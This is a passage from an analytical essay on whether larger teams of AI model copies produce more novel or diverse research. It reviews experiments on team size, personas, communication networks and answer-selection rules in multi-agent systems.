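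An operator loses this variety if all the copies rely on one search. *Agon* (2026) is a research system built from many agents. One agent chooses which papers to read and gives each to a reader agent, which writes notes for a shared wiki. The system reads about 400 to 2,000 papers per topic, and later agents work from the wiki. The wiki reduces repeated reading and helps the system avoid repeating published research. But if the first agent overlooks an obscure paper, the later agents are likely to miss it too.

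### Why a larger group might read more recent work

So far, the preference for popular work looks like a habit of each copy, which would be as strong in one copy as in a hundred. Group size could still matter if copies read each other's results. Suppose each copy can read 100 items before it chooses an experiment, and each of its colleagues has posted two new results. A copy that reads all of its colleagues' results can then read 94 older items if it works in a group of four, but only 22 in a group of forty.

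Alemohammad and colleagues observed a related effect when they added models' own papers to the collection. After eleven rounds, the 120 original papers made up 8.3% of the collection and received 15.6% of the citations. That was almost twice the share they would have received if the models had cited papers at random, but most citations still went to the new papers because there were so many of them. Large groups of copies could likewise write so many papers that older work receives only a small share of citations, even if no copy preferred recent results.

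### Does AI use narrow what scientists study?

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), including James Evans from the small-team study, examined how using AI affects human scientists' research. They searched 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. They then used embeddings to measure how widely the topics varied within random batches of papers. The papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than those that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as many researchers crowding around a popular topic without building on each other's work.

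Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not. Their teams had 1.33 fewer members on average, so in this case smaller teams went along with a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues found that the main reason for the narrowing seemed to be the availability of data, because AI methods are easiest to use where a lot of data already exists. That reason could apply to copies too, since they can start work immediately on a public dataset but not on a question for which nobody has collected data.

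This study is only indirect evidence about copies because people chose the topics and most of the AI methods were older than language models. The data also can't establish that AI caused the narrowing. According to *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), theory doesn't determine whether AI increases or reduces scientific creativity overall.

### Telling copies to look for neglected work

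If large teams know the older literature but don't use it, an operator may be able to correct the same habit in copies with an instruction. For example, the instruction might require each copy to start from a paper that is at least 20 years old and has fewer than 20 citations. Copies would probably find such papers better by searching a database than from memory, because a database can filter by date and citation count regardless of what the model tends to recall.

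Many neglected papers probably contain nothing useful, but copies can read a lot of them. If one in 200 contains a promising idea, and a copy recognises it half the time, a group that reads 2,000 papers will find about five. An operator could also give each copy a different decade or journal to search. Forty copies would then explore more of the old literature than four, the reverse of the pattern in human teams.

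An instruction to search older work might change a copy's references but not its research. The copy could cite a paper from 1974 in its introduction and then run the experiment it would have run anyway. Rewards for quick results could also push it back towards recent methods that already work.

The experiments on models' citations don't show how well such an instruction would work. Algaba and colleagues asked models for relevant references, and Liu and colleagues asked for references that fit a sentence, so their results show what models cite by default. Alemohammad and colleagues came closer to testing a remedy, but they changed what the models could see rather than what the models had to look for. A direct test would give some copies the instruction and others only the topic, then compare the experiments they propose. Judges who can't see the references could decide whether the old papers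 had changed the proposals.

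## What happens when the number of agents is varied?

An operator can run a task with three copies of a model and then with six, without changing anything else. Several researchers have done this or something close to it. Their agents proposed research ideas, solved practical problems or looked for equations, and the researchers measured how new or accurate the results were.

### Simulated research teams

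*Many Heads Are Better Than One* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces VirSci, a system in which each agent plays a real scientist. The agent can look up that scientist's research interests, citation record and past collaborations, but not their name. A randomly chosen leader invites collaborators, and the team agrees on a topic. The members then take turns proposing or refining ideas. They keep the three they are most confident about, vote for the most novel and write it up as an abstract.

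To score the abstract, Su and colleagues compared it with papers from before and after a cut-off date:

overall novelty = (HD × CI) / CD

HD is the abstract's average distance in meaning from the five most similar earlier papers, and CD is its average distance from the five most similar later ones. CI is the average number of citations those later papers received. Each figure is scaled so that the average for papers from the same year is 1.

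Teams of eight that talked for five turns scored highest. Su and colleagues attribute the lower scores of larger teams to coordination problems and groupthink, and say the pattern agrees with the finding that small teams are more disruptive. The agreement is weak, because disruption among human teams falls as soon as a second author joins, while VirSci scored best with eight members. Teams of eight also used more computation than smaller ones, since eight agents make 40 contributions in five turns and four make 20.

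The score also partly measures popularity. An abstract with an HD of 1.2, a CD of 1 and a CI of 0.5 scores 0.6, while one with an HD of 1, a CD of 1 and a CI of 2 scores 2. The second is closer to existing work but scores more than three times as high because its subject became popular. On 200 abstracts, the score correlated at 0.52 with human experts' ratings of novelty, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in those ratings.

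Team make-up also mattered, with scores highest when about half of the scientists the agents were playing had not worked together before. Larger teams did best with a wider mix of specialities than smaller ones. Copies with different profiles in their contexts may therefore gain more from extra members than copies with the same profile, though Su and colleagues did not compare the two.

A similar system, in *Dynamic Knowledge Exchange and Dual-diversity Review* (2025), also did best with eight agents, but the improvement over four was not significant.

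In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested teams of two to eight agents. Each team started from a recent paper on language processing, with one agent playing each of the paper's authors. Larger teams therefore started from papers with more authors, and may have worked on different subjects from smaller teams. The variety of ideas fell as the teams grew, while novelty showed no clear trend.

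The loss of variety may come partly from how variety is measured, as the share of ideas that don't closely match any other idea. An idea on a longer list has more chances to match another, and larger teams kept more ideas. In each round, the five teams of eight kept an average of 126 ideas in total, or about 25 per team, while the five teams of two kept 75, or about 15 per team. If any two ideas had a 0.5% chance of matching, about 93% of the ideas on a list of 15 would be unique, but only 89% on a list of 25. Variety would then appear to fall even if each agent were as inventive as before.

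### Three agents or six

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison of team sizes in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, which covers both human and agent teams. Each team had to agree on one creative solution to a problem, such as plastic waste, employee turnover, or an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". The 114 human teams had three or six members and up to 12 minutes per problem.

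GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in plain language so that the style would not reveal who had produced it. Five human judges then rated each idea for novelty and usefulness. Hu and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score.

| Team | Novelty | Usefulness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4.1 agents | 0.479 | 0.606 | 0.280 |
| Six GPT-4.1 agents | 0.511 | 0.558 | 0.271 |
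| Three people | 0.320 | 0.553 | 0.155 |
| Six people | 0.287 | 0.600 | 0.142 |

Larger teams of agents produced more novel but less useful output, while larger teams of people showed the opposite pattern. Overall creativity did not change significantly with team size in either group.

The evidence is much stronger for the agents than for people. Among people, the rise in usefulness was barely significant, and the drop in novelty was not significant at the 5% level. A change in novelty that large would occur about 9% of the time if team size made no difference. Participants also formed their own teams, so people who signed up in teams of six may have differed from those who signed up in teams of three.

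Hu and colleagues suggest that large teams of agents may have too many ideas to agree on a practical one. Another possible explanation is their procedure. Every team of six began by generating ideas, and in nearly all conditions each agent saw the earlier ideas and had to produce a different one. The sixth agent had to go further from the obvious answers than the third, because it had five ideas to avoid instead of two. In a separate comparison of teams of three, agents that couldn't see each other's ideas produced less creative results, mainly because the ideas were less novel. Seeing each other's work can therefore make copies' ideas more varied, at least when the copies are instructed to differ.

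Team size mattered much less than the way the agents worked together. In teams of three GPT-4.1 agents, average novelty was 0.313 when the agents generated ideas and picked the one they rated highest, and 0.613 when they repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the best so far. That difference is about nine times the effect of doubling the team. Team size also affected when the second kind of discussion could end early, because the same idea had to win three times in a row in small teams and six times in large ones.

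Hu and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1 in teams of both sizes. They tested o3, a reasoning model, in teams of three and found that the form of discussion made little difference when o3 reasoned at length. They suggest that such a model already does internally some of what a discussion would do. If so, enlarging a team of reasoning models might add less novelty than it did with GPT-4.1, but they did not test this.

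### Teams with personas

Hu and colleagues gave some GPT-4.1 agents personas describing real participants in the human experiment. In some teams every agent had the same persona, and in others each had a different one.

| Personas | Novelty | Usefulness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.269 |
| Same for all agents | 0.461 | 0.587 | 0.258 |
| Different for each agent | 0.480 | 0.585 | 0.267 |

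Giving agents personas made their ideas less novel and more useful, with no significant change in overall creativity. Ideas were only slightly more novel with different personas than with identical ones, and less novel in both cases than with no personas. Hu and colleagues think a persona may limit an agent to realistic ideas that suit the character.

This result is a problem for an operator who hopes to make a team of copies more varied by giving each one a different persona. But the judges rated only the team's final idea, so the result doesn't show how varied the agents' earlier proposals were. A persona also differs from a role such as critic or planner, which gives an agent a job in the discussion.

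### One long attempt or ten short ones

A larger team usually gets more computation, which could improve its results by itself. *The Weight of Teamwork* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by allowing 50 model calls per problem, however many agents shared them, although the amount of text could still differ. The task was to find an equation that fits a set of measurements. Each agent saw the names and descriptions of the variables and five rows of data, then wrote a short argument and one equation.

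Shi and colleagues tested the chosen equation on data that the agents had not seen:

Q = −log<sub>10</sub>(NMSE + 10<sup>−10</sup>)

NMSE is the equation's average squared error divided by the variance of the values it has to predict. An equation that always predicts the average value has an NMSE of 1 and a Q of about 0. Each tenfold drop in NMSE raises Q by 1. The tiny constant keeps Q finite when an equation fits perfectly.

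The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, the small model from the debate experiments, on 100 problems. The agents in these runs worked independently, and the system returned the equation with the lowest error on the training data.

| Trajectories | Calls in each | Average Q | Problems with a better fit than the average value | Median number of distinct equation forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −0.53 | 11 | 2 |
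| 2 | 25 | −0.30 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.10 | 19 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.17 | 38 | 15.5 |

Ten trajectories beat one by 0.70 on average, which means an error about five times smaller. They did better on 86 of the 100 problems, but the median gain was only 0.11, or an error about 1.3 times smaller, so much of the mean gain came from large gains on some problems. Even with ten trajectories, the fits were poor, and on 62 problems the chosen equation did no better than predicting the average.

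The single agent seems to have got stuck early. Its best score rose by only 0.01 between the tenth call and the fiftieth, and on 81 problems at least 80% of its equations had the same form. Agents in the group of five repeated themselves about as often, but different agents repeated different equations. The group's variety therefore came from the agents' separate starts rather than from wider exploration by each agent.

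The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that adding agents may not stop a model's ideas from clustering. In this experiment, though, the number of forms grew almost in proportion to the number of independent trajectories and showed little sign of levelling off at ten. The trajectories also got shorter as their number rose, so Shi and colleagues can't tell how much of the gain in accuracy came from having more trajectories and how much from restarting more often.

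### When agents see each other's equations

Shi and colleagues then kept the number of agents at five, with ten rounds of work, and changed who could see whose answers. In the ring, each agent read the latest answer from its predecessor. In the star, one central agent exchanged answers with the other four. In the complete network, every agent read what all the others had written in the previous round.

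With the same rule for choosing the final equation, the ring scored 0.33 lower than five independent agents. The star scored 0.03 higher and the complete network 0.10 higher, but both differences could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues also ran 41 of the problems with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The ring again scored lower than independent agents, this time by 1.18, and the results for the other two networks were again uncertain.

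The ring also had the least variety, with a median of two distinct forms, compared with five for the star, seven for the complete network and 8.5 for independent agents. This is surprising because an agent in the ring sees only one colleague. If each visible colleague added the same pressure to conform, the complete network should have had the least variety.

Timing may explain the difference. Agents in the ring worked one after another, so an equation could pass through several of them within a single round. In the complete network, every agent worked from the previous round's answers. Shi and colleagues propose testing a ring whose agents work in parallel.

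More forms did not reliably mean better answers. When Shi and colleagues compared each network with independent work problem by problem, the change in the number of forms had almost no correlation with the change in score for the ring (−0.02) or the complete network (0.08), and a weak one for the star (0.26). They had planned to stop there but ran a more detailed test, which didn't support the explanation either. Many of the extra forms may have been bad equations.

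All three networks had five agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether a ring of ten would do worse than a ring of five. A larger network might lower the effective team size further, or it might contain enough separate starts to make up for the copying.

### How the choice of a final answer changes the ranking

Each group wrote 50 equations but could return only one. Shi and colleagues applied different selection rules to the same sets of equations, without rerunning the agents. The table shows the average difference in Q from independent agents under the same rule.

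| Rule for choosing the equation | Ring | Star | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest training error, all rounds | −0.33 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| Lowest training error, final round | −0.39 | −0.48 | −0.75 |
| Most common form, final round | −0.38 | −0.58 | −0.78 |
| Most common form, all rounds | −0.26 | −0.41 | −0.59 |
| Last equation written | +1.61 | +0.17 | +1.22 |

Under the first rule, the complete network had the highest estimate and the ring the lowest. Under the next three rules, the order of the networks was reversed, and independent agents had a higher estimate than any network. Some of these differences are uncertain, but for Qwen the rule clearly changed several of the gaps between the networks and independent agents. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the estimates were too imprecise to tell whether the rule changed those gaps.

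The agents in the complete network seem to have found equations about as good as those of the independent agents, then dropped them on some problems. A rule that searches all the rounds, rather than only the final one, can recover an equation from round three that the agents later dropped. The typical loss was tiny, so a few problems with large losses account for most of the average loss.

A rule that picks the most common form discards a good equation that only one agent wrote. Returning the last equation makes the result depend on whichever agent wrote last. The ring looks best under this last-equation rule, but Shi and colleagues include the rule as a stress test and don't recommend it.

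A research laboratory also has to choose how to select among its copies' proposals. Suppose forty copies each write a proposal, and one proposal is unusual and promising. A vote would probably pass over it, while a director who reads all forty might choose it. The laboratory's published work could therefore look cautious or bold depending on the selection method, even if the copies had the same ideas.

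### Novel ideas and disruptive ones

None of these experiments measured disruption, which depends on what other researchers do after an idea appears. The practical reason, according to Chen and Zhang, is that an idea a model has just generated has no citation history. A novelty score only compares the idea with earlier or competing ones.

An idea can be very novel without being disruptive. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, one of the five highest-scoring answers to the "sorry" problem was a minty strip for the roof of the mouth that blocks the wearer's breath when it detects the word. This idea is unlikely to start a field of research. A plain new method that makes older ones unnecessary, however, might get an ordinary novelty rating and still be highly disruptive.

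Novelty and disruption can also change in opposite directions as a team grows, as they did in Wu and colleagues' data on human teams of up to about eight authors. VirSci also scored highest with eight agents, and Hu and colleagues' teams of three and six are within the same range. A team of six copies could therefore produce work that is more novel than that of a team of three but less disruptive.

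VirSci's score comes closest to measuring later influence, but it uses the citations of similar papers by other people. Nobody in the field read the agents' abstract, so it could not have affected their later work. The formula also lowers the scores of some ideas that might have redirected a field. If everyone in a field went on to study larger models, an abstract that proposed a promising alternative would score lower because it would be far from all the later papers.

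Another problem is that averages can hide disruptive work, which is rare. In Hu and colleagues' study, the human teams' ideas were much less novel on average than the agents' and made up only about 7% of the total. But among the ten most novel ideas for each of the six problems, 12 of the 60 (20%) came from the human teams. Comparing the average novelty of ideas from three and six agents therefore doesn't show which size produces more of the rare, extremely novel ideas.

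### How well these tasks stand in for research

Proposing ideas is a fair test of one early step in research. A group that never has an unusual idea is unlikely to open a new direction, so a clear drop in novelty as groups grew would be a bad sign for large groups. A rise would be less informative, because a group could still give up an unusual idea later, when it divides its budget or decides which experiments to stop. Hu and colleagues' teams had to settle on one idea, so their task included some of the pressure to agree, but no agent had to spend weeks working on that idea or defend it after a failed experiment.

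Finding equations is a better test of whether agents search separately, because a computer can check every candidate and count the distinct forms. But it is a worse test of disruption, because the experimenters fix the problem, the variables and the measure of success in advance, and even a perfect equation only answers the question they set. Shi and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to developmental research, and it suggests that independent trajectories can help even there, at least with a weak model that tends to repeat itself.

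The evidence is also limited to small numbers, since Hu and colleagues' largest teams had six agents and Shi and colleagues ran at most ten trajectories. If a copy is influenced mostly by its first few teammates, small teams may already show the main effect of consensus. But the burden of reading everyone's results or competing for computing time might appear only with dozens of copies.

An experimenter could get closer to measuring disruption by using other agents as the later researchers. Groups of four and forty copies would each write papers on the same topic, and the experimenter would add these papers to a library of older work. New agents would then use the library to choose their own projects and cite the papers they used. After a few hundred projects, the experimenter could calculate a disruption index for each paper the groups wrote. The new agents should come from several models,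 because copies of the original model might prefer the ideas they would have had themselves. The index would still show only what AI agents choose to build on, but unlike a novelty rating, it would measure whether the papers changed later research.
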